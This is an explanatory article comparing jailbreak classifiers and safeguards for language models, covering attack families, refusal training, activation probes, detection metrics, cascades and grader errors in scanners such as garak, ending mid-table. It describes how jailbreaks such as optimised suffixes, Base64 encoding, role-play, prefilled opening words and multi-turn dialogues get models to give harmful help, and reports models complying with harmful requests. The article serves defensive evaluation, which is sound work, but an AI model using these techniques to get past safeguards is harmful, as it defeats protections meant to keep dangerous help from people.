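# Jailbreak classifiers compared: why detection rates differ by attack family, and what that means for layered defences

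## What the safeguards are and how their errors are counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model so that it gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but that training fails against many jailbreaks, so companies that offer a model to the public typically put further components around it. A safeguard, or layer, is any component that can stop a harmful exchange: the model's trained refusal, a classifier on the incoming or outgoing text, or a detector that reads the model's internal state. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection of abuse. With the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added classifiers on the model's activations, which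 are the numbers the network computes as it runs.

Such layers block some kinds of attack better than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that, at the same setting, blocked every prompt containing a machine-optimised string of characters and none of a hundred fluently written attacks. A single figure for how well a safeguard works therefore means little without knowing the attack, the model behind the safeguard, the setting and how errors were counted.

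### One request through a protected model

When a user sends a disguised request for help with a chemical weapon, an input classifier checks it first. The simplest kind computes perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, and blocks text that resembles gibberish. More computationally demanding ones include guard models, which are separate language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An input classifier can stop an attack before the main model runs, but it can only examine the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful request into fragments and scatter them through a long, harmless text. The complete request never appears in the input, and the main model has to assemble it from the fragments.

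If the classifier passes the prompt, the protected model processes it along with the rest of the conversation. Refusal training has an advantage here because a model that can decode a cipher or translate a sentence can recover the request in plain form. However, it is also the layer that jailbreaks target. Alotaibi and Ahmed, drawing on earlier work, note that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model generates, so a prompt that gets the model past its opening words has already defeated much of this layer. The model also does not always either fully comply or refuse. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes "safe-completions", a form of training that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting users by intent. A model trained this way may discuss a dual-use topic in general terms and leave out the actionable detail,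 so an answered request is not necessarily a failure.

An activation probe is a small classifier that runs alongside the model and takes its activations as input, the vectors of numbers the network produces for every token. The simplest version multiplies an activation vector h by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, written σ(w·h + b). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that the model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, whereas checking all traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. They apply their probes to prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues also apply theirs to the answer as the model generates it. A probe can pick up signs of harmful content that the wording hides, but only patterns resembling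 its training data, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting somebody else's model usually lacks.

The output classifier comes last and checks the answer. A jailbreak succeeds only if it produces a harmful answer, so the evidence should be plainest here. But attackers can get a model to write in substitutions or metaphors, and some of these make no sense without the prompt that set them up. Cunningham and colleagues address this with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Checking outputs is also slower. In *SoK*, a review and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the same detection model added more delay on the output side than on the input side because it had to wait for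 the text. Classifiers that check the answer in batches during generation avoid some of that wait.

The word "probe" can refer to an attack as well as to an activation probe, which is a defence. Security scanners are programs that send many test attacks to a model, and their makers call each test prompt a probe and a group of similar prompts a probe family.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same general way. Wang and colleagues sort them into five:

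- Manual jailbreaks: people write these by hand, often as role-play or an invented scenario, and share them online.
- Optimisation-based jailbreaks: an algorithm searches for text, such as a suffix added to the request, that raises the chance of compliance.
- Generation-based jailbreaks: a second language model writes the attack prompts and, in many versions, revises them after each refusal.
- Implicit jailbreaks: the prompt conceals its purpose through encoding, word substitution, splitting the request into parts, or translation into a language where the model's safety training is weak.
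- Multi-turn jailbreaks: the attacker approaches the harmful subject over several messages, each of which may look innocent.

This grouping into five families is a convention. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks, uses the same five, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven, with separate families for persuasion and encoding. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also has five, but one of them is for attacks that present the request as a function or a piece of code. Sorting the same attacks differently can change a per-family average, so it is safer to compare studies by individual named attack.

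### From flags to harmful answers

A safeguard's detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of a set of attacks that it flags. Its pass rate is the remaining share, which it lets through, whether or not the model then answers harmfully. Its false-positive rate is the share of a set of harmless requests that it flags. A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer, whichever component caused it, so a system can have more false refusals than any one classifier's false-positive rate would suggest.

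The attack success rate belongs to the whole system. It is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer after every safeguard, including the model's own refusal. Somebody has to decide which answers were harmful, and that is the job of the grader: a program, a model or a person that judges responses after the fact. For an input classifier that leaves the prompt unchanged, a simple product links the two figures:

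attack success rate = pass rate × share of the passed attacks that the model answers harmfully

When the second factor is small, a system can look safe even if its classifier catches almost nothing. Wang and colleagues report both rates for Prompt Guard, a small input classifier from Meta, placed in front of the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of their nine attacks show the range of results.

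| Attack | Classifier's pass rate | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 0.940 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MultiJail (request in Bengali) | 1.000 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| X-Teaming (adaptive multi-turn dialogue) | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.910 |

Of 100 DrAttack prompts, 94 passed the classifier and 10 led to a harmful answer, the same number as with no classifier. For the other 84 that passed, the model refused or gave an answer too weak to count, since the grader counted only responses with the highest of five harm scores. The classifier flagged none of the Bengali prompts, yet attack success stayed below 5%. It also let X-Teaming prompts through, and the model answered in 91% of those attempts. A developer who put this classifier in front of a less resistant model because of DrAttack's 0.100 success rate would be relying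 on protection that the classifier had not supplied.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same gap with undisguised requests. Their likelihood filter blocked none of 100 such harmful prompts, yet the attack success rate was only 0.07 with or without the filter.

Published pass rates also need checking, because papers define them differently. Xin and colleagues count an attack as passed when neither the input filter nor the output filter flags it, even if the model refused. For classifiers on the output, Wang and colleagues count only missed harmful content, and their pass rate equals the attack success rate for each guard model they ran on outputs. An unflagged refusal therefore raises Xin and colleagues' pass rate but not Wang and colleagues' pass rate for output classifiers.

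### Thresholds and AUROC

Most classifiers produce a score and flag anything that scores above a chosen threshold, called the operating point. A detection rate can't be interpreted without it, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. The usual method starts from a false-positive budget. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the budget as α, score a calibration set of harmless prompts, and put the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. If α is 1%, 99% of the calibration prompts score at or below the threshold. In use, the false-positive rate stays within the budget only as far as real traffic resembles the calibration set.

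Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many attacks each would stop.

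A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack in a family receives the same score, higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows 5% false positives must be higher than 95% of harmless scores, so it is also higher than every attack's score, and the detector catches none of them. Tehabsim and colleagues measured something close to this on a detector that reads activations. On one family of optimised suffixes, its AUROC was 0.918, but at a nominal 5% false-positive budget it detected 0.2% of the attacks, one prompt in 500.

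### Why a 1% false-positive rate is high

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and runs a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are attacks.

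By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are attacks is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of attacks among all requests, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% catches ten more attacks, but the share of flags that are attacks stays just under 1%. Keeping detection at 90% and cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 8%. For half of all flags to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009%, or fewer than one harmless request in 10,000.

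The 100 attacks per million are an assumption, and real proportions differ between services, but there is little doubt that harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of detection as attacks change, makes the same observation about real use and therefore measures detection at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If it blocks the request, 9,999 harmless requests go unanswered; if it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, somebody reads more than 10,000 conversations to find 90 attacks. Graders have the same problem when few attacks succeed. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the example of a grader that is only three times as likely to flag a real success as a harmless response. When 5% of attempts succeed, about six of every seven jailbreaks it reports are false.

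### Veto stacks and cascades

Developers can combine two safeguards in two basic ways, which have opposite effects on errors. In a veto stack, any one safeguard can block the exchange, so an attack has to get past all of them. As long as the safeguards' decisions don't affect each other, adding another can raise the detection rate and the false refusal rate but can't lower either.

In an ordinary cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and a stronger one checks only what the first flags. The system blocks only what both flag, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are both lower than those of the first classifier alone.

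If two classifiers each have the 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate of the example above, and their errors are statistically independent, a veto stack of the two detects 99% of attacks and flags 1.99% of harmless requests. Per million requests, that is 99 catches and about 19,900 false alarms. A cascade detects 81% of attacks and flags 0.01% of harmless requests, or 81 catches and about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged requests are attacks. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since detectors often miss the same attacks. Without it, the stack's detection rate could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the cascade's anywhere from 80% to 90%.

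The cascade doesn't have to lose that much detection. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, an exchange that the first stage flags goes to the second stage instead of being refused outright, so the developer can set the first threshold low and let it flag a good deal of harmless traffic. If the first classifier caught 99% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, the same independent second stage would bring the overall detection rate to 89.1% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, and the expensive model would run on about a tenth of requests.

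Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. Their activation probe passes requests that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one. Only requests with uncertain scores in between go to a language model. Because the probe can flag some requests alone, the rule that a second check lowers both rates does not apply to this design. Its effect on those rates depends on where the two thresholds are set.

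The rule for veto stacks also has a limit, because it assumes that each member judges the same text it would judge alone. Some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, which changes what later layers receive and how the model responds. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a false-refusal rate of 0.60 for their stack from its members' separate results, but measured 0.83 on the assembled system.

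## One unguarded model: why it resists some attack families and fails others

Even without a classifier, a model's own refusal training stops many jailbreaks, but its success varies widely by attack. Wang and colleagues tried nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, with no guardrail around it. One attack drew harmful answers in 2% of attempts and another in 91%. Vicuna-13b-v1.5, an open model from 2023 with weaker safety training, is a useful comparison because it faced the same attacks.

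| Attack | How it works | Prompts | Success, Llama-3 | Success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | People wrote them and shared them online | 1,000 | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| GCG | An algorithm searches for a suffix | 100 | 13% | 89% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm evolves readable prompts | 100 | 2% | 66% |
| TAP | An attacker model tries and prunes many versions | 100 | 13% | 53% |
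| LLM-Fuzzer | A helper model varies human-written templates | 100 | 49% | 82% |
| DrAttack | The prompt splits the request into parts | 100 | 10% | 78% |
| MultiJail | The request is in Bengali | 315 | 4.4% | 25.4% |
| ActorAttack | A fixed series of messages approaches the subject | 600 | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| X-Teaming | Attacker models adapt a dialogue as it goes | 100 | 91% | 96% |

GPT-4o graded the answers, and any answer below its top harm score counts here as resistance. Most of the samples are small, so the order of GCG, TAP and DrAttack is uncertain. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 7% for AutoDAN's 2% and about 8% to 21% for a 13% result. The differences between AutoDAN, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming are far too large to be due to chance.

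The attacks were also tested under different conditions. LLM-Fuzzer could query the model up to 200 times, so its 49% is not the chance that a single prompt works. The in-the-wild prompts, MultiJail and ActorAttack did not adapt to the model's responses. These three also came with their own harmful requests, whereas the other six attacks started from the same 100 requests. Results differ widely even within a family, both between LLM-Fuzzer and TAP, which use a second model to write prompts, and between ActorAttack and X-Teaming, which are multi-turn.

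### Competing objectives

A developer trains a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict, for example by giving instructions that the model can't follow while refusing. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this "competing objectives" and tests it by keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only the competing instruction. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests when the prompt told it to open with an agreeable phrase, and with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. When the prompt's rules excluded the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests, compared with none when the rules were reversed. These differences amount to only five and eight requests.

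Role-play prompts exploit this conflict, because a refusal would break character. But the conflict alone doesn't explain how often they work, since the in-the-wild prompts succeeded almost half the time on Vicuna and less than 8% of the time on Llama-3, though both models follow instructions. Training against familiar prompts could account for the difference. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and that model resisted every role-play attack they tried. The training didn't carry over to other methods. An attack that split up the sensitive words succeeded on 59% of requests, and at least one of 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

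LLM-Fuzzer's 49% also fits this explanation, since the attack starts from human-written templates and alters them until the model may no longer treat them as familiar. AutoDAN fits less well. It also produces readable prompts, and it optimised them against Llama-3 in advance, yet only two of its 100 attempts succeeded. Competing objectives may explain why such prompts can work, but they don't predict which of these two attacks will succeed more often.

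### Unfamiliar inputs and limited ability

Wei and colleagues also proposed "mismatched generalization". A model learns to read many languages and formats from its pretraining text, which is much larger and more varied than its safety-training data. It may therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when they were encoded in Base64 and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% when they were in plain English.

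Llama-3 did better against the two disguised attacks, DrAttack and MultiJail, than against most of the others, although on this explanation it should be weakest against disguised requests. Either its safety training covered or generalised to these forms of request, or the model was too poor at handling them to give much harmful help.

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from failures to understand. Wei and colleagues separated them by sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones. In the Base64 attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of requests, refused 6% and gave unclear replies to the other 91%. It also failed on a harmless control request in the same form. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies, so the stronger model was more vulnerable because it understood the requests.

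Of the 315 Bengali prompts in Wang and colleagues' table, 301 failed against Llama-3, but the success rate doesn't show how many the model refused and how many it answered badly. Vicuna, a model from the previous year, gave fully harmful answers to about 80 of the same prompts. Unless Llama-3 is worse at Bengali than Vicuna, inability is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two models. A more direct check would be to ask Llama-3 harmless questions of similar difficulty in Bengali and grade how useful its answers are.

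Developers can't count on a model's limited ability as a defence for long. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* and found that Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on factual recall.

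### Refusals that depend on the opening words

The claim that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply comes largely from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their untrained base versions, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position in a harmful answer, it is

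D = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where the sum is over every possible next token v, p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v, and q(v) is the base model's probability. A value of zero means that the two models make identical predictions. For the Llama-2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

This pattern matters because the probability of a complete answer is a product:

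P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Safety training can bring the chance of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to begin one. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model may be as likely to continue it as it was before training. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded in 42.1% of cases with five tokens supplied and in 57.0% with 40.

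The researchers then trained the same model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Because this experiment changed the suspected cause, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It suggests that shallow refusals account for a good part of GCG's success, though probably not all of it, since half of the successes on the second set remained. The size of the effect is uncertain because about half of the safety examples in training were ordinary refusals from the first word, and the extra training on those may have helped too.

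Wang and colleagues found that GCG succeeded in 89% of attempts against Vicuna and 13% against Llama-3. Llama-3 may be able to refuse later in a reply than Vicuna can, or its opening refusal may be harder to suppress. The success rates don't show which explanation is right, but supplying Llama-3 with the first few tokens of a harmful answer would help decide.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-turn attacks, still accepts this explanation and treats shallow safety training as a known property of today's models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the explanation. Its experiments insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn partway through a harmful answer. The activations at those tokens separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The activations may therefore still carry a usable signal of harm well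 after the model has stopped acting on it, and an activation probe could detect it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Llama-3 is much more resistant than Vicuna to single-prompt attacks, but only slightly more resistant to multi-turn attacks. For the single-prompt attacks, the success rate against Llama-3 is lower by 76 percentage points for GCG, 68 for DrAttack and 64 for AutoDAN. For the multi-turn attacks, it is lower by only 5 points for X-Teaming and 1 for ActorAttack.

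Each of the main explanations can account for this result. If Meta's safety training consisted mostly of single requests, a long dialogue is an unfamiliar input. After several cooperative messages, the model's tendency to continue also competes with its tendency to refuse. Its next reply may start as cooperatively as the earlier ones, which would bypass a shallow refusal. Because these explanations can all be fitted to the result afterwards, it gives little support to any of them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes why models fail under particular attacks as insufficiently understood.

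The attacks also differ in more than one way. X-Teaming used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its attacker, while TAP used the older and smaller Vicuna-13b. The gap between X-Teaming's 91% and TAP's 13% could therefore reflect the dialogue format, the stronger attacker or both. Running the two methods with the same attacker and the same number of queries would separate these explanations.

A successful attack can also have more than one cause. Wei and colleagues combined an agreeable opening, rules against refusing and Base64. Separately, these succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests to Claude v1.3, and together they succeeded on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalization, because techniques that fail separately can together take a prompt outside the range of the safety training. That is plausible, but a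 combination can also add a second conflict between objectives, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

### When people choose the attacks

Automated attacks follow a fixed procedure, whereas people change technique when something isn't working. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports a red-teaming challenge, in which participants attack a model to expose its weaknesses. In two-hour sessions, 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, writing mostly in Italian. Minerva-7B is a small model pretrained on Italian and English. Of the students' 1,364 dialogues, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in each dialogue by hand and grouped them into seven families.

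| Family | What the attacker does | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or sets a scene | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against refusal | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Surrounds the request with distracting tasks | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, appeals to emotion or applies pressure | 18.3% | 14.4% |
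| Data poisoning | Builds up false premises or bad examples in the conversation | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the surface form of the request | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or an unrestricted mode | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many dialogues used several techniques, and each success counts towards every family the dialogue was labelled with. Dialogues with no identifiable technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Ready-made triggers from automated attacks, which the researchers counted separately, had the highest success rate at 23.5%, but this is based on only 51 dialogues.

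The table does not reliably rank the attack families. Encoding succeeded in 13 of 139 dialogues and data poisoning in 34 of 198, and their 95% intervals overlap (roughly 6–15% and 13–23%) even if every dialogue counts as independent. The students also chose their own techniques. A popular family includes more casual attempts, while a difficult one may attract either the most skilled participants or those who have run out of other ideas. Encoding's low rate could be because Minerva resisted the attacks, Minerva couldn't decode the prompts, or the students encoded them badly.

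The tasks weren't equally difficult either. In one, students had to get around an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions, and 48% of attempts succeeded. About half of all successes came from tasks like this, such as extracting a secret word, rather than from tasks involving harmful content or privacy violations. A technique that students used often on those easier tasks would look more effective than it is at getting dangerous help.

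Success rates also varied among techniques within a family. Telling the model how to begin its answer succeeded in 31.1% of the dialogues that used it, compared with 11.9% for the goal-conflict family as a whole. That agrees with Qi and colleagues' account of opening words, although the students often combined this technique with others.

The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps detection. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of 91 successful dialogues as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. The test contained no harmless conversations, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5 becoming more likely to flag any conversation.

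### Results on newer models

Current commercial models are much more resistant than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but most still resist some attack families better than others. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on up to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

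| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting of one prompt) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewording) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The near-zero rates for fixed disguises slightly exaggerate the difference, because Franco counted each of six disguises as a separate attempt, while one TAP attempt includes many prompts. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the disguises together would have worked on only about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. Encodings and templates like those that worked against GPT-4 in 2023 are now weak on their own, but attacks that rewrite the request in fluent language still work.

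Franco reached the models through an interface that returned only text, so a failed attempt may reflect a filter in the service rather than the model's own refusal. Against TAP, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among prompts that got a reply, the success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from attempts that got no reply.

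Persuasion's 7.6% success rate against Fable 5.1 is 18 times its rate against Fable 5, but this comparison needs similar caution. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a more skilful attacker may write more persuasive prompts. Success also depended on the subject of the request. Opus 4.8 was weaker against both TAP and persuasion on technical subjects such as exploit development, while persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 about psychological manipulation.

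A separate benchmark, *aiXamine* (2026), found the same pattern in models from several companies. It scores robustness from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. GPT-5 scored 98.8 against fixed jailbreaks and 96.8 against ciphers, but 75 against PAIR. Grok 4.1 scored 38 against PAIR and Gemini 3 scored 20, although both scored above 94 on the other two tests. Developers have closed some gaps between generations. Claude's score against ciphers, for example, rose from 71.6 for version 3.5 to 99.9 for version 4.5. A large difference between attack types is not inevitable, since Claude 4.5 scored 96 against PAIR and the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.

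Adaptive attacks often succeed with very little adaptation. Franco found that most successes came within one or two rounds of rewriting. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with five conversations per model, attacks succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the four successes came in the first round. The sample is too small to compare the models, and Gemini faced fewer attacks because the attacker model refused to write some of them.

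## How a test decides that a safeguard failed

Every attack success rate depends on how replies are judged harmful. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while Franco required four of five judge models to agree. Automated scanners classify thousands of replies in a single run, often by much simpler rules. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, is a useful example because its documentation describes its rules in detail.

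### How a scan works

A user of garak chooses a target, which can be a model or a web service that returns text, and the probes to run against it. Each probe sends one or more prompts of a single attack type, such as role-play or encoded text. One or more detectors then score each reply from 0.0 (no hit) to 1.0 (a hit, meaning that the attack exposed a vulnerability). These detectors only grade replies and do not block them. Finally, an evaluator turns the scores into passes and failures and reports a rate for each probe and detector.

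According to its documentation, version 0.15.0, the release available in June 2026, tests ten replies per prompt by default. At that setting, a result of 840/840 means that all ten replies to each of 84 prompts passed. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than passing replies to 840 different attacks would be.

The garak user guide warns that the tool's scores have no scientific validity and that users can't meaningfully compare scores from different probes. The scores have no common scale, and each detector works differently. Ranking attack families by their garak failure rates therefore goes beyond what the tool's developers claim for it.

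### Detectors that look for refusals

Three of garak's detectors look for what its developers call mitigation messages, signs that the target declined the request. The oldest, MitigationBypass, searches the reply for a fixed list of phrases and registers a hit if it finds none. The phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations used to train Vicuna.

A newer detector, ModernBERTRefusal, replaces the list with a trained classifier. It is a version of ModernBERT-base, a small model suited to classifying text, fine-tuned on about 19,900 synthetic samples labelled as refusals or non-refusals. It can process up to 8,192 tokens of a reply. As with the list, a hit means that the target did not refuse.

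The third detector, Prefixes, checks only how the reply begins. According to its documentation, a hit is a reply that starts with a common refusal phrase, whereas the other two detectors count non-refusals as hits. Averaging the three hit rates would mix refusals with non-refusals.

A separate group of detectors in garak uses a language model as the judge, by default Llama-3-70B-Instruct. One of them, Refusal, still checks only whether the target declined. Another, Jailbreak, checks whether the reply contains harmful content that addresses the request. Its default instructions follow JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and count a reply as safe if it opens agreeably but nothing harmful follows. For multi-turn attacks, variants of both detectors skip the intermediate messages and score only the adversarial one. Otherwise, a refusal detector would register a hit each time the target cooperated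 with an innocent early message.

The graders themselves can be tested against human labels. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of a detector's hits that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Four replies scored two ways

Suppose a bakery's chatbot has instructions to keep its shortbread recipe secret, and a user tries to extract it. The recipe is a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. One grader counts a failure if the reply contains neither "I'm sorry" nor "I can't". The other counts a failure only if the reply contains a usable recipe.

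| Kind of reply | Reply | Refusal phrases | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't share that recipe." | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal in unusual words | "That one stays in the kitchen." | Failure | Safe |
| Evasive non-answer | "Shortbread has a long history, and every baker has a favourite." | Failure | Safe |
| Disclaimer, then compliance | "I'm sorry, I can't promise it will match ours. Mix 100 g sugar, 200 g butter and 300 g flour, then bake until golden." | Safe | Failure |

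The two graders agree only on the plain refusal. The failure rate is 50% with the phrase grader and 25% with the content grader, but these figures understate how much the graders disagree. Neither of the two replies that the phrase grader counted as failures contained the recipe, and the phrase grader missed the one reply that did.

A good trained refusal classifier should recognise the second reply as a refusal. It would still count the third as a failure, because changing the subject isn't refusing. How it classified the fourth would depend on how its developers labelled mixed replies in the training data.

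These errors affect some attack families more than others. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies in Wei and colleagues' Base64 test were unclear, so a grader that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a success rate of 94% instead of 3%. Translation attacks cause a similar problem. The phrase list in MitigationBypass is in English, so a refusal in Bengali would count as a successful attack unless somebody translated it first.

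A test can also record a failure when the filter worked. If a service blocks a request with an unusually worded notice, a phrase grader may count the block as a successful attack. According to garak's documentation, an empty reply also fails any test in which the model is expected to object.

### Errors in the scanners of 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, measured how often such verdicts were wrong. They ran four scanners (garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval) against four models with about 5,000 attack prompts, then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. Garak's results on two of the models were as follows, with the grader's error in brackets.

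| Attack category | Reported success, Llama 3 8B | Reported success, Command R |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 39% (10.7%) | 73% (17.2%) |
| Prompts to continue offensive text | 21% (15.4%) | 23% (26.4%) |
| Requests for malicious code | 45.8% (16.6%) | 74.3% (18.3%) |

Brokman and colleagues treat these errors as margins around the success rates. On Llama 3, this gives overlapping ranges of roughly 28–50% for jailbreaks and 6–36% for offensive continuations, so grader error might explain the 18-point difference between their success rates. On Command R, the difference is 50 points and the ranges don't overlap. Brokman and colleagues say the largest error, 26.4%, corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

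Some of the published error rates are hard to interpret. The paper gives garak error rates of 0.05% to 0.2% on optimised suffixes, but the researchers labelled only 60 such prompts, and a single mistake among 60 would be 1.7%. These figures can't be ordinary error rates, so they don't show that garak graded suffix attacks almost perfectly. They may be fractions printed with a percent sign.

The scanners also reported very different jailbreak success rates for the same model. On Llama 3, the rate was 39% with garak, 45% with CyberSecEval, 10% with Giskard and 7% with PyRIT. The scanners used different prompts and different graders, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from each.

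The individual mistakes resemble those in the bakery example. A Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the target had said it was willing to produce unethical content. In a PyRIT test, the target gave a refusal and a compliant answer in the same reply. The judge model recognised the harmful part but decided that any refusal made the whole reply safe. Giskard's judge model made the opposite mistake. It marked a clear refusal to help with hacking as a failure because the reply didn't offer a way to report the incident, a requirement that Giskard had generated itself.

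PyRIT's language-model graders had the lowest errors overall, but for multi-turn attacks on Llama 3, PyRIT reported 9% success with an error of 22.7%. The labelled set also excluded ambiguous replies, which probably made grading easier than it is in practice. The results are for late-2024 software, including garak 0.9, so the error rates of garak's current detectors may differ. They still show that a scanner's reported success rate needs its own error measurement.

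### Six research graders on the same replies

Researchers mostly use purpose-built graders, which they often validate separately and on different data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same two sets of human-labelled replies.

| Grader | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | A classifier based on Llama 2 13B decides whether the reply shows the harmful behaviour |
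| JailbreakBench | A language model gives one overall verdict |
| JailbreakRadar | A language model checks that the reply adds substance, gives or offers the requested help, and stays relevant |
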